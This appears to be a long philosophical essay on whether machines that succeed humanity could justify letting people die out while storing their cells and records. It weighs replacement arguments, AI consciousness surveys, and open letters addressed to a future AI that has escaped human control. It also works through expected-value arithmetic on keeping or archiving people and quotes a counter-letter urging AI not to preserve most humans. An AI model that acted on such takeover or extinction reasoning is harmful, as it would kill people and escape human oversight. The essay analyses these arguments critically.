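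Barnett compares machines replacing people to each human generation dying and leaving the world to others who did not exist before. But parents usually die after raising their children, and not because their children refused them medicine. The comparison supports premise 4 by making an Earth without people seem less bad. It doesn't support premise 3, because the people who die lose just as much.

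He thinks a machine civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours, and that we should not assume either. That is a fair reply to someone who is certain that a machine world would be worthless. It is less useful to machines deciding whether to let people die, because we already know that human beings are conscious and that many of them are glad to be alive, and we know less about what a machine civilisation would be like.

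Some people who work on AI go further than Barnett. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarianism in AI companies, quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that human extinction "would be OK" if we were holding the universe back. It also reports that Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior to us. His estimate is weak evidence of how common the view is.

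### Would the machines feel anything?

A world of machines that felt nothing could be busy and ingenious without being good for anyone in it. The three arguments make different assumptions about this:

| Argument | Are the machines conscious? | How good are their lives? | What should happen to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller | People can build conscious minds | Much better than ours, for fewer resources | They should choose to be replaced |
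| Shulman and Bostrom | Suitably designed AI could be, though some kinds of moral status may not require it | Potentially far better per unit of resources | They should keep a share |
| Barnett | We have little reason to assume they are not | Unknown, so perhaps better or worse | Their extinction would be terrible, but need not end all value |

Most experts doubt that today's AI systems are conscious, but they take the possibility that future ones will be much more seriously. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports two surveys of specialists. In one, published by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers in 2026 and mainly about infants, 6 per cent of respondents said that some current AI systems were conscious and 39 per cent said that some future ones would be. The question had no "unsure" option, so some of those who left AI out may have been undecided. In the other, Caviola and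 Saad asked 67 specialists in 2025 about computers with subjective experience. The median answers were a 90 per cent chance that such computers are possible in principle and a 50 per cent chance that someone will create one by 2050.

AI researchers gave similar answers. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), their median estimate was a 1 per cent chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The survey covered 582 researchers, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026).

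These figures are opinions that nobody has a way to test. NDTV's *Can AI Become Conscious?* quotes a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, who compared AI systems with several scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system was conscious but saw "no obvious technical barriers" to building one with the features that count as signs of consciousness under those theories. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, however, thinks consciousness is unlikely to come from computation at all. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both that AI is obviously not conscious and that it probably already is.

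The machines might say they know better than any survey, because conscious beings can tell that they are conscious, but the last ten thousand people would have no way to check whether the machines felt anything. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* points out that AI systems learn from human writing, so they can talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they have any. Machines descended from such systems could describe their joy in detail without ever having felt it.

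Even if the machines were conscious, that alone would not make their world good enough. SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher* describes Tom McClelland's distinction between being conscious and being sentient, which means having experiences that feel good or bad. A self-driving car might experience the road ahead without caring where it was going. A planet full of such cars would contain no happiness, however much they experienced, so it could not make up for happy human lives that never took place.

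### What would the machines want?

Even sentient machines might have no interest in creating happy minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if it were built the way people are building it now. They answer the charge that they care only about humans in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website. They say they care about minds in general, including very strange ones that run on computer chips, and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They object to building it soon because they expect the result to be terrible by nearly anyone's standards.

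They reason that most possible goals have nothing to do with the happiness or variety of other minds. A powerful AI with such a goal would take whatever resources it could reach and prevent any other civilisation, including alien ones, from growing there. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns every human for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, and no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody enjoys them, because the AI never had feelings and has killed everyone who did.

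The parable is a reply to the view that more intelligence or complexity must make the universe better. It doesn't prove that every machine civilisation would be like this, since the prediction is about AI that people build without understanding it well. The machines in the opening example look slightly more promising than the puppeteer, because they took the trouble to collect people's cells and memories. But, like a museum collecting beetles, they could have done this without caring how people feel.

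### The utility monster

Even if the machines are sentient, happy and kind to one another, they might not be entitled to what people need. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that always gains far more from a sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Nozick thought this was a reason to reject the theory, and most people would agree. Shulman and Bostrom accept that on a simple utilitarian view we should give all our resources to super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful", but they do not recommend it.

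*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish between one being that outweighs us and many beings that outweigh us collectively. We may be horrified at starving a town to delight one monster, but if we could rescue either a million strangers or ten thousand, many of us would rescue the million. A million machine minds that needed energy to stay alive would have claims quite like our own. If the machines instead wanted the energy to create a million new minds, those minds would not yet exist to have claims, and on a person-affecting view there would be no duty to create them.

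Gaining more from something does not usually entitle anyone to take it. A concert pianist may not take a good piano from a neighbour who plays badly, even though the pianist would get more out of it. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which limit what we may do even to bring about a better result, often treat giving away our own possessions as admirable but optional, and giving away other people's as wrong. This counts heavily against machines that seize farmland, but less against machines that already own the land fairly and refuse to share the food, because people would then need a claim to the machines' help.

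People might answer that they are allowed to put their own species first, much as states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom take the idea seriously but warn that people have used similar reasoning to defend racial oppression. Machines could also use this argument to justify putting machines first. That might excuse them for spending little on people, though few of us think loyalty to a group excuses killing outsiders.

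Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. If digital minds make the world vastly richer, that share could still give people far more than they have now, and the super-beneficiaries would give up almost nothing.

The compromise would also protect against a mistake about consciousness. Let *p* be the chance that the machines are sentient with good lives, and suppose that if they are, they get *k* times as much well-being as people would from the same resources. If they are not, they get none. Setting the value of giving everything to people at 1, the expected value of giving people a share *s* is

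$$(1-s)\,pk + s$$

With *p* at 50 per cent and *k* at 1,000, giving the machines everything has an expected value of 500, and the compromise has one of about 499.95. A strict follower of the total view would still give the machines everything. But keeping people lowers the expected value by only about a hundredth of one per cent, and it removes a 50 per cent chance that nobody is left to enjoy anything. Machines would need to be very confident in their own judgement to reject that precaution.

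AI Frontiers dismisses the human share as a "terrarium" and argues that utilitarians would choose AIs over people if they had to choose. AI Frontiers is right that the compromise works only when both groups can survive. Shulman and Bostrom themselves think the arrangement would be harder to keep stable than to describe when machines vastly outnumber people. But the machines in the opening example did not have to choose between themselves and people, because they had spare land.

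### Robots as humanity's heirs

In 2024 the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça argued that humanity has value in itself and that we should prevent its extinction. They proposed that if a threat such as an incurable virus made this impossible, humanoid robots could pass on what was valuable about people. This proposal falls between replacing people and storing them. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher similarly argues that robots with a mixture of human and non-human qualities could provide a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after ours, and that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful.

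Unlike an archive, robot heirs could keep human practices going without a break. An archive might hold a recording of Marta's lullaby and the cells needed to clone her, but nobody would sing the lullaby until the machines opened the archive. Robots could keep singing it, and building kayaks, while there were no people. But robot heirs alone would not bring any human being back, and if the robots felt nothing, they would pass on songs that no one enjoyed. The two plans could be combined, with the robots raising the first children from the archive.

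Lavazza and Vilaça offer their proposal as a last resort for an extinction that people cannot prevent. It does not support machines that let humanity die out when they could have prevented it, just as a woman's will leaving her house to her son does not justify him in withholding her medicine.

### Reasons never to open the archive

Other arguments for ending humanity rely more on how bad people are than on how good machines could be. Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), argues that humans are destroying other species and that evolution has made them cruel to each other. Children with stepfathers, for example, face a higher risk of abuse, which he compares to male langur monkeys killing infants that other males fathered. He doubts that education can remove such tendencies. He would rather build machines with our art, science and best moral theories, and then have humanity "exit,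 stage left".

Dietrich considers the objection that these machines would be decent but dull. If we gave them a finished scientific view of the world, they might never feel awe, and so might create no art or profound science. He replies that the problems of philosophy, such as why there are subjective points of view, would baffle them as much as they baffle us, and that bafflement can turn into wonder. His claim about education is weaker, because England's murder rate has fallen to roughly a twentieth of what historians estimate for the fourteenth century, while English people's genes have hardly changed.

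Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that wants only to help us and understands ethics better than we do. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, because evolution gave them an "existence bias" that makes them cling to life. It also finds that people, on reflection, think relieving suffering is more urgent than adding happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if no more self-conscious beings came into existence on Earth.

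Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction, and he does not say what the superintelligence would do about its conclusion. He admits that its claim about suffering might be false, or could become false if new technology changed human brains so that life was worth living. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that the machine's conclusion depends on how its designers told it to do ethics. If it learned people's values from what they choose, it would never conclude that their wish to live was a bias. Gloor also thinks Metzinger leaves out people's goals, which can make a life worth continuing even with a lot of pain. He prefers removing suffering to ending births, partly because far more people could support removing suffering.

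If Dietrich or Metzinger's superintelligence is right, the machines have a reason never to recreate people from the archive. A child cloned from a frozen cell would inherit the evolved tendencies that made Dietrich want humans to leave. Metzinger's superintelligence would object to recreation for much the same reason as Benatar, and might see no point in preserving the cells. It might also have doubts about a machine civilisation. Metzinger has long argued that nobody should risk creating artificial consciousness, because computers could copy a suffering mind any number of times.

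Machines that agreed with Shiller would also have little reason to recreate people from the archive later. If they can make better use of a field than people can when the last person dies, that will probably still be true a thousand years later, since the frozen cells will be the same and machine minds may have improved.

A defender of the preservation argument therefore needs a reason for letting people die that later stops applying. For example, the machines might need nearly all the available energy for 500 years to prevent something that would destroy all life on Earth, and have plenty afterwards. They could also wait until they knew how to edit the tendency to suffer out of the stored genomes. But if they could make that edit for children created from the archive, they could have offered it for any children the last ten thousand people wanted to have.

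## How serious is the loss of unpredictable human abilities and insights?

Premise 5 of the preservation argument is that the archive holds everything important that would disappear. The most direct objection concerns people who are never born, because an archive can hold only what people have already been, made or recorded. Much of what we admire in human history depended on accidents, such as which sperm reached an egg, how one child's brain grew, or who met whom at university. No such accidents would happen during a gap in human existence, so the ideas that might have come from them would not exist for the machines to store.

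In the *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) suggests to a future AI that a few people among many billions may produce "dramatically out-of-distribution insights". An example is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data a system learned from. An AI that had read every novel published before 1900 might write a very good nineteenth-century novel but never come up with *Ulysses*.

If the machines missed a rare gene variant because they sampled too few people, they could take more blood samples, but no amount of sampling could include a woman who would have been born in the 500th year of the gap. Nobody can say what she would have achieved. We can only estimate how much people like her tend to contribute, and whether somebody or something else would have made the same contribution.

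### Accidents of heredity

Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, so a couple could have

$$2^{23}\times 2^{23} = 2^{46}\approx 70\ \text{trillion}$$

genetically different children, about 600 times the number of people ever born. The real figure is far higher, because paired chromosomes also swap pieces before a parent passes them on. Most couples have a few children at most, and the other combinations never exist.

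Every child also has about 70 mutations that neither parent had, so the 132 million children born each year have about nine billion new mutations between them. Each of the genome's three billion letters could change into any of three others, so there are also about nine billion possible single-letter changes. Some positions mutate much more often than others, but most changes that a child can survive have probably already occurred in someone alive today. The machines could also make such changes by editing DNA. The gap would mainly prevent new combinations of existing variants.

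The importance of gene combinations depends on how genes work together. If each variant adds a little to a trait independently of the others, children tend to resemble their parents. In *Emergenesis*, Lykken, Bouchard and colleagues (1992) argue that some traits depend instead on a whole configuration of genes, and so may not run in families. Suppose a talent requires ten particular variants, and a mother carries one copy of each, on ten different chromosomes. Each of her children has a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten from her. Identical twins have every configuration in common, and Lykken and colleagues point to odd personal habits shared by identical twins who grew up apart.

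Racehorse breeders have trouble reproducing exceptional ability. Secretariat won the 1973 Belmont Stakes by 31 lengths, and none of his more than 600 foals matched him, although several won major races. Lykken and colleagues suggest that human genius may also be emergenic, meaning that it depends on a particular combination of genes, but they call this more speculative. Later research mostly suggests otherwise, since most inherited variation in traits such as height seems to come from genetic variants whose effects add up. But that research covers whole populations and is weak evidence about the few people at the extreme.

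Emergenesis would partly support the preservation argument, because a clone inherits the complete combination of genes. Frozen cells would therefore be the best way to repeat a rare combination that had already occurred, but they would not help produce one that had never occurred.

### Accidents of development

Animals with the same genome can turn out differently. *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* (2013) followed 40 inbred mice living together in one large enclosure. According to National Geographic, antennas tracked a radio tag in each mouse for three months. As the mice got older, they differed more in how evenly they spread their time across the territory. Those that roamed more widely also tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, roaming could account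 for 20 per cent of the variation in new neurons. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes a later group of 38 mice, in which some kept exploring for twelve weeks while others gradually settled down.

Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) added a proper comparison in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*. They put 40 genetically identical female mice in an enclosure with four connected compartments and kept another 40 in ordinary cages, five to a cage. After 105 days they compared the two groups on 28 measures. The mice in the large enclosure varied more in how long they explored objects, how quickly they got used to an open arena and how many of their new neurons survived, but not in body weight, organ size or blood chemistry. The typical mouse explored objects for about as long in either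 group, but a few from the large enclosure explored for much longer than any caged mouse.

Some of these differences may have arisen by chance, since 28 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce one or two false positives on average. The number of new neurons also had no clear relation to behaviour this time, and exploring a flower pot is very different from writing an opera. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that cloning a great composer would reliably produce another one.

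The machines could also reduce human variety by accident. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that even mice without genetic diversity can differ because their mothers behave differently. If the machines raised a hundred children on the same ideal routine, fewer might become unusual adults than if a hundred families had raised them with different homes, hobbies and quarrels.

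### Do inventions need geniuses or crowds?

A gifted person may also need to meet the right people. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree, posted pages of theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. At least two other English mathematicians had already failed to see the value of his work. Hardy brought him to England, where they worked together for five years. If Hardy had ignored the letter too, much of what Ramanujan discovered might have stayed in his notebooks.

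Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, doubt that invention depends on rare geniuses. They compare a society to a brain in which people are the neurons, and trace new ideas to lucky accidents, recombination of old ideas and small improvements. Henrich (2009) similarly thinks that small additions explain more inventions than heroic individuals do. If this is right, humanity would lose more during the gap from conversations that never took place than from geniuses who were never born, and the archive could not hold either.

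*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses Tasmania to explain what can happen when fewer people share ideas. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait in Australia had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these became rarer and disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

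In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners improve on it by luck, and a larger group has more chances of such luck. Average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, and *β* is how much copies vary. If a skill is so hard to learn that *α* is eight times *β*, it will improve with more than about 1,700 learners and decay with fewer. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800. The logarithm means that each doubling of the population adds the same amount to the rate of improvement, so the second billion people add much less than the first.

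In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject this explanation. The link between population size and skill disappears if people copy whatever is most common, or learn only from their parents, as studies of small societies suggest children mostly do. A shrinking group could also compensate by practising harder. Henrich had already calculated that learning from parents merely slows the change, as long as people sometimes copy the most skilled. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people do this, and Vaesen and colleagues see no evidence that justifies assuming it of any ancient population.

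Population size only partly explains innovation. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites research in which music and language did not clearly change faster in larger populations, and in which large groups sometimes invented less than small ones. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* gives more weight to a population's diversity than to its size. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, groups that have developed separately produce further inventions when they meet and combine their knowledge.

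### The best of a million and the best of eight billion

Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, like height. The best of *n* people will then lie roughly

$$\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and about two thirds of them fall within one of the average.) The best rises very slowly, because each further step above the average is much rarer than the last.

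Impact might instead follow a power law with an exponent of 2, in which case people with ten times the impact are a hundred times rarer. The highest impact among *n* people then grows in proportion to the square root of *n*.

| Number of people | Best on a bell curve, in standard deviations above average | Best under the power law, compared with the best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 0.1 times |
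| 1 million | 5.3 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 6.8 | 89 times |
| 132 billion | 7.2 | 363 times |

The first rule slightly overstates every figure (the true average for a million is nearer 4.9), but the differences between the rows are about right.

The last row represents the people who would not be born during a 1,000-year gap, at today's birth rate. If every birth has the same chance of producing the best person at any given thing, there is a 53 per cent chance that this person would be one of them rather than one of the 117 billion humans born so far. They would raise the expected record by only about 0.1 standard deviations on the bell curve, but by 46 per cent under the power law.

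The seriousness of the loss also depends on whether achievements add up. Under this power law, the top 1 per cent of people account for only 10 per cent of the total impact, and the single best person among eight billion for about a hundred-thousandth. If progress consists mostly of many useful contributions, the loss depends mainly on how many people are missing. The highest level anyone reaches matters more when one person must solve a problem that defeats everyone else, or when we value the greatest works for their own sake.

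### How unequal are human achievements?

We can't learn from intelligence tests whether ability follows a bell curve, because their designers scale the scores to produce one. Achievements are far more unequal than a bell curve would imply. The physicist Sidney Redner examined the citations of 783,339 scientific papers published in 1981. Nearly half had none, while the most cited fitted a power law close to the one in the table. Later researchers found that other lopsided curves fit citations about as well, including some in which the highest count grows more slowly as more papers are included. In 2012 Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis studied 198 groups of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a power law described their results better than a bell curve in 94 per cent of them.

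But citations and awards measure attention as well as ability. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people download unknown songs. Some listeners could see how many times others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise a song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another. If the composer of a hit had not been born, another song would probably have become a hit instead.

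The evidence therefore favours a loss between those shown in the two columns. Talent may vary much less than fame, but a small advantage in talent can still matter enormously if it lets someone solve a problem nobody else can.

Chance also produces people whose ideas do great harm. The American engineer Thomas Midgley developed both leaded petrol, which poisoned people across the world, and the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. A gap in human existence would prevent the births of people like him, and of anyone who might have designed a worse weapon or founded a murderous movement. Someone who counts the absence of geniuses against the gap has to count the absence of these people in its favour. The objection therefore works only if human originality does more good than harm overall. Rising life expectancy over the past two centuries supports that claim, but nuclear weapons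 and engineered diseases make it less certain for the future.

### Would the insights only arrive late?

The machines might reply that recreated people would eventually have the same ideas. According to an LSE blog post, Alfred Russel Wallace formulated the theory of natural selection at the same time as Darwin, and both Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell filed papers for a telephone. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently.

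We can't learn from such lists how many discoveries depended on one person. Once somebody has published a result, others stop looking for it, and a result that nobody finds never appears on a list. Independent invention can also take a very long time. By about the first century BCE, Greek craftsmen had built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device that used dozens of gears to predict eclipses, and we know of nothing as complex from the next thousand years.

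A delay in human insights would at least do less harm while humanity was extinct than at other times. If a cure for a disease arrives a thousand years late, people normally die of the disease in the meantime, but during the extinction nobody would be alive to catch it.

The reply works better for science than for art. If Watson and Crick had not worked out the structure of DNA, someone else would soon have done so, but nobody else would have written *Middlemarch*. Still, the recreated people might write novels that were just as good. Cohen's conservatism protects existing valuable things, not unwritten novels, so the loss would have to be that humanity produced fewer great novels overall.

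Whether the gap reduces the number of these accidents depends on when humanity finally ends. If the gap only postpones births, it only postpones the accidents too. If humanity has a fixed deadline in a million years, a gap of 1,000 years has a 0.1 per cent chance of removing the greatest composer who would ever have lived. The 53 per cent figure is much higher because it leaves out everyone born after the gap. Unpredictable abilities are therefore a strong reason to fear a permanent end, or a gap that takes up much of the time humanity has left, but a weaker reason to fear a gap of 1,000 years followed by a long future.

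### Could machines supply the surprises?

A computer can easily produce random variation by shuffling stored genomes or stringing words together. But almost everything it makes this way will be worthless, so the machines would also have to recognise the rare good result.

AI systems are best at finding unexpected ideas when they can check an answer or keep a score. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, made a winning move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, repeatedly alters computer programs and keeps those that score best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needed.

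Language models have given very similar answers on tasks that have no score. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more similar to each other.

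Uniformity matters because similar minds do not count as separate tickets in the lottery. If the performance of any two minds has a correlation *ρ*, the best of them will on average beat the mean by only

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

times as much as the best of the same number of independent minds. At a correlation of 0.9, a million minds would do no better than about ten independent ones, and a trillion would do no better than about fifty. This assumes that machines and people have the same average and vary equally. Machines that were much better on average could afford to be alike.

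The uniformity may also be fairly easy to reduce. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, and this made the models' creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. A machine civilisation could go further by building minds with different designs and giving them different experiences. Today's models are therefore poor evidence that machines must think alike.

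Results in mathematics give some support to the stronger reply that machines will surpass human discoverers. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and scored one point short of a gold medal. A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limits, enough for gold.

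Olympiad problems test whether a machine can answer questions that people have chosen. Discovery also involves choosing the question, and outsiders often can't tell who did that. Suppose a company announced that its AI had discovered a new enzyme, and biologists replied that they had studied the enzyme for years and shared their findings with the AI. The AI might still have contributed something important, but the case would be weak evidence of what machines could discover without people.

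People and machines may also discover more together. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 and found that players made better and more novel decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Machines would have no human partners between humanity's extinction and its recreation.

In *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, Baek (2018) offers a more abstract reason not to worry. He defines good as "uncomputability", the freedom to act in ways that no program could predict, and infers that self-reflective AI could go on creating good after humans died out. But unpredictability has no value on its own. A long run of coin tosses is unpredictable, yet nobody would miss it. Ramanujan's theorems were valuable because they were both surprising and true.

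If machines become better than people at science, the objection becomes much weaker for discoveries that would be useful whoever made them, but less so for abilities that we admire as human achievements. A car is faster than any sprinter, yet people still care who wins the Olympic 100 metres. Similarly, a machine could write a perfect song about growing old without replacing one written by someone who was growing old.

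### Are people valuable only for their ideas?

Chakrabarti describes most people as the "infrastructure" and "genetic feedstock" that allow a few to produce great things. A nurse who raised three children and never had an original idea might fairly object. If rare insights were the only reason to keep people alive, machines would have no reason to care for anyone too old or ill to invent things, and no reason to keep anyone alive once the machines could produce better insights themselves.

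The objection from unpredictable abilities doesn't have to make this mistake. Its claim is that the archive would lack something valuable, and people can also matter for other reasons. The nurse's claim to medicine falls under premise 3 and does not depend on what she or her children might discover. The line between geniuses and everyone else is also less sharp on Muthukrishna and Henrich's account, in which ordinary people supply many of the small improvements.

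The philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of natality allows a broader version of the objection. Arendt thought that each birth brings someone into the world who can begin something new, and she had political action in mind more than invention. A child may become the first person to make a lonely neighbour laugh, or may persuade two feuding families to talk. Such acts are also unpredictable, and they matter to the people involved even if nobody records them. The loss is then spread across all the missing lives, not just those of a few geniuses. It is also harder for machines to make up, since a better theorem would not replace a friendship. But people who think adding new lives is neither good nor bad may reject this version of the objection.

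### Would a small population be enough?

If the machines maintained a population of ten thousand people through the 1,000 years, they would have about 160,000 children at today's birth rate, compared with 132 billion in a world as populous as ours. If talent follows the bell curve, the most talented of the 160,000 would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, against 7.2 for the most talented of the 132 billion, so the small population would preserve a good part of the range of human ability. It would preserve very little of the extreme if impact follows the power law, because the best of the 132 billion would have about 900 times the impact of the best of the 160,000.

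The machines could help such a population do better than populations of its size usually do. They could keep making any tool that people forgot how to make, which would prevent losses like those in Tasmania. They could also encourage several communities with different customs and let them visit one another, so that each could learn from the others. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* warns that variety creates difficulties as well as opportunities. People might also reasonably resent machines that arranged their lives to make them more inventive.

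Unpredictable abilities and insights would still appear in a population of even ten thousand people. Keeping that many alive would greatly weaken an objection to the gap based only on the loss of all human novelty, though anyone who wanted the rarest achievements would want billions. The archive's frozen cells can't produce ideas, so they couldn't make up the difference while the gap lasted.

### Simulating the people who were never born

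The machines might try to get human insights without human bodies. They could combine stored genomes on a computer, simulate the brains that would develop from them, and let the simulated people grow up, meet and argue. Nobody can do this today, but researchers have tried a much simpler version. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched participants' answers about 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

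Predicting how someone will answer a standard survey is very different from predicting an idea that nobody has had. The survey model used what its subjects had told interviewers. The machines would have no interview with a person who was never born, so they would have to work out her whole life from her genome and surroundings.

To learn what an unborn composer would have written, the machines may have to simulate her in enough detail for her to live through the years that led to it. Baek relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no single procedure can answer any interesting question about what every possible program does. The theorem doesn't prove that a particular brain is unpredictable, since many particular programs are easy to predict. But the mouse experiments suggest that small early differences can grow, and a simulation that left out the details might miss the accidents that made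 someone exceptional.

If a detailed simulation of a human is conscious, the machines running it would have created a person. If humanity requires human bodies, it would still be extinct, but people with human minds would exist again. They could suffer, want things and object to how the machines treated them. Running a million simulated childhoods to find one great composer would make the machines responsible for a million lives, and switching everyone off afterwards would look like mass killing. If the simulation is not conscious, it would harm no one in this way, but it might also leave out whatever the composer's experience contributed to her music.

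## Should the machines keep people alive or rely on the archive?

If simulations can't supply human insights, the machines may one day want living people. They could keep some alive in case they do, or let everyone die and rely on the archive. Both options preserve some option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open when one might later learn something relevant to it. Living people take more resources to keep than frozen cells, but the machines could not be sure that the cells would ever become people.

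### Letters to a future AI

Several writers have put this choice to the machines directly, in open letters they hope future AI systems will read. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2017) addresses an AI that has escaped human control and wants something unrelated to people, such as the largest possible number of paperclips. He offers around 40 arguments intended to show that it will end up with more paperclips if it spares humanity, so his case doesn't rely on its kindness. Readers objected that a man pleading for his life is hardly an impartial adviser. That is true, but an AI could check most of his reasoning for itself.

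A longer version, *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), argues that an AI should put off irreversible actions until it has finished improving itself and exploring the universe, because its picture of the world will change as it learns. Killing people would remove half its options, since an AI that spares them can still kill them later. Turchin counts even one person's death as an irreversible loss of information.

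But as a fallback, Turchin asks that if the AI has to kill humanity for some reason, it wait as long as it can and do it reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them. It could then reconstruct people when matter and computation are more plentiful. This is close to the preservation argument, but Turchin is pleading for the least bad kind of extinction and doesn't suggest that a brain scan would make it acceptable.

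In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote a similar letter, and Chakrabarti later expanded it to cover the whole living environment people depend on. Both letters suggest that wiping people out and resurrecting them could take more resources than keeping them alive, and that resurrected people would be much less willing to trust the machines. Aliens might also distrust the machines if they had picked up Earth's old radio signals and could tell that the people they met were replacements. Chakrabarti asks only for a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years.

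One reader of the 2023 letter, answering as an AI with no interest in people, said it would probably keep some for a while because they would use few resources. But its first priority would be to work out its best strategy, and once it knew whether people were useful, uncertainty would no longer be a reason to keep them. This is a good reply, because option value can justify waiting only while there is something left to learn, so it supports delaying extinction but doesn't permanently guarantee survival. The delay could still be very long if the machines had to search other galaxies before they could be sure.

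*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a counter-letter that urges AI not to preserve most of humanity, objects that nobody has done the calculations behind the claim that resurrecting people would take more resources than keeping them alive. It also points out that keeping an example of a species doesn't require billions of individuals, and suggests that a few thousand people would be enough.

### Doing the arithmetic

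Suppose the machines consider only their own expected gains. Let

- *K* be the cost of keeping people alive until the machines know whether they want them,
- *A* the cost of making and maintaining the archive for the same period,
- *p* the chance that the machines will later want people,
- *V* the value people would then have for them,
- *R* the cost of an attempt at recreation, and
- *s* the chance that the attempt succeeds.

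If the machines keep people, they can expect to gain *pV* − *K*. If they rely on the archive, they can expect *p*(*sV* − *R*) − *A*. They attempt recreation only if they want people, and they pay for the attempt even if it fails. Keeping people is therefore better when

$$p\,[(1-s)V + R] > K - A$$

The left-hand side is what the machines can expect to lose later by choosing the archive, through failed attempts and the expense of recreation, and the right-hand side is what they save now. The formula ignores discounting, which would give later gains and costs less weight. It also assumes that recreation is worth trying, so that *sV* is greater than *R*.

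Say there is a 10 per cent chance that the machines will want people, who would then be worth 1,000 units to them. Recreation would cost 50 and work 70 per cent of the time. The left-hand side is then

$$0.1\times[0.3\times 1{,}000 + 50] = 35$$

so the machines should keep people if doing so costs up to 35 units more than the archive. The answer changes a great deal with the two probabilities:

| Chance of wanting people | Chance that recreation works | Extra cost worth paying to keep people |
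|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 35 |
| 10% | 99% | 6 |
| 1% | 70% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 50 |

The last row, like the letters, compares keeping people alive with certainly having to resurrect them. The letters' point about expense is weaker than it looks, because the machines would have to feed living people whether or not those people proved useful, but would pay for resurrection only if they needed it. If the chance of needing it were one in ten, a perfectly reliable resurrection could cost nearly ten times as much as keeping people alive and still be the cheaper plan, before counting the archive's small cost.

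Their point about trust is stronger. If resurrected people were worth only 500 units because they distrusted the machines, the machines should spend up to 70 extra units to keep the originals alive, twice as much as before.

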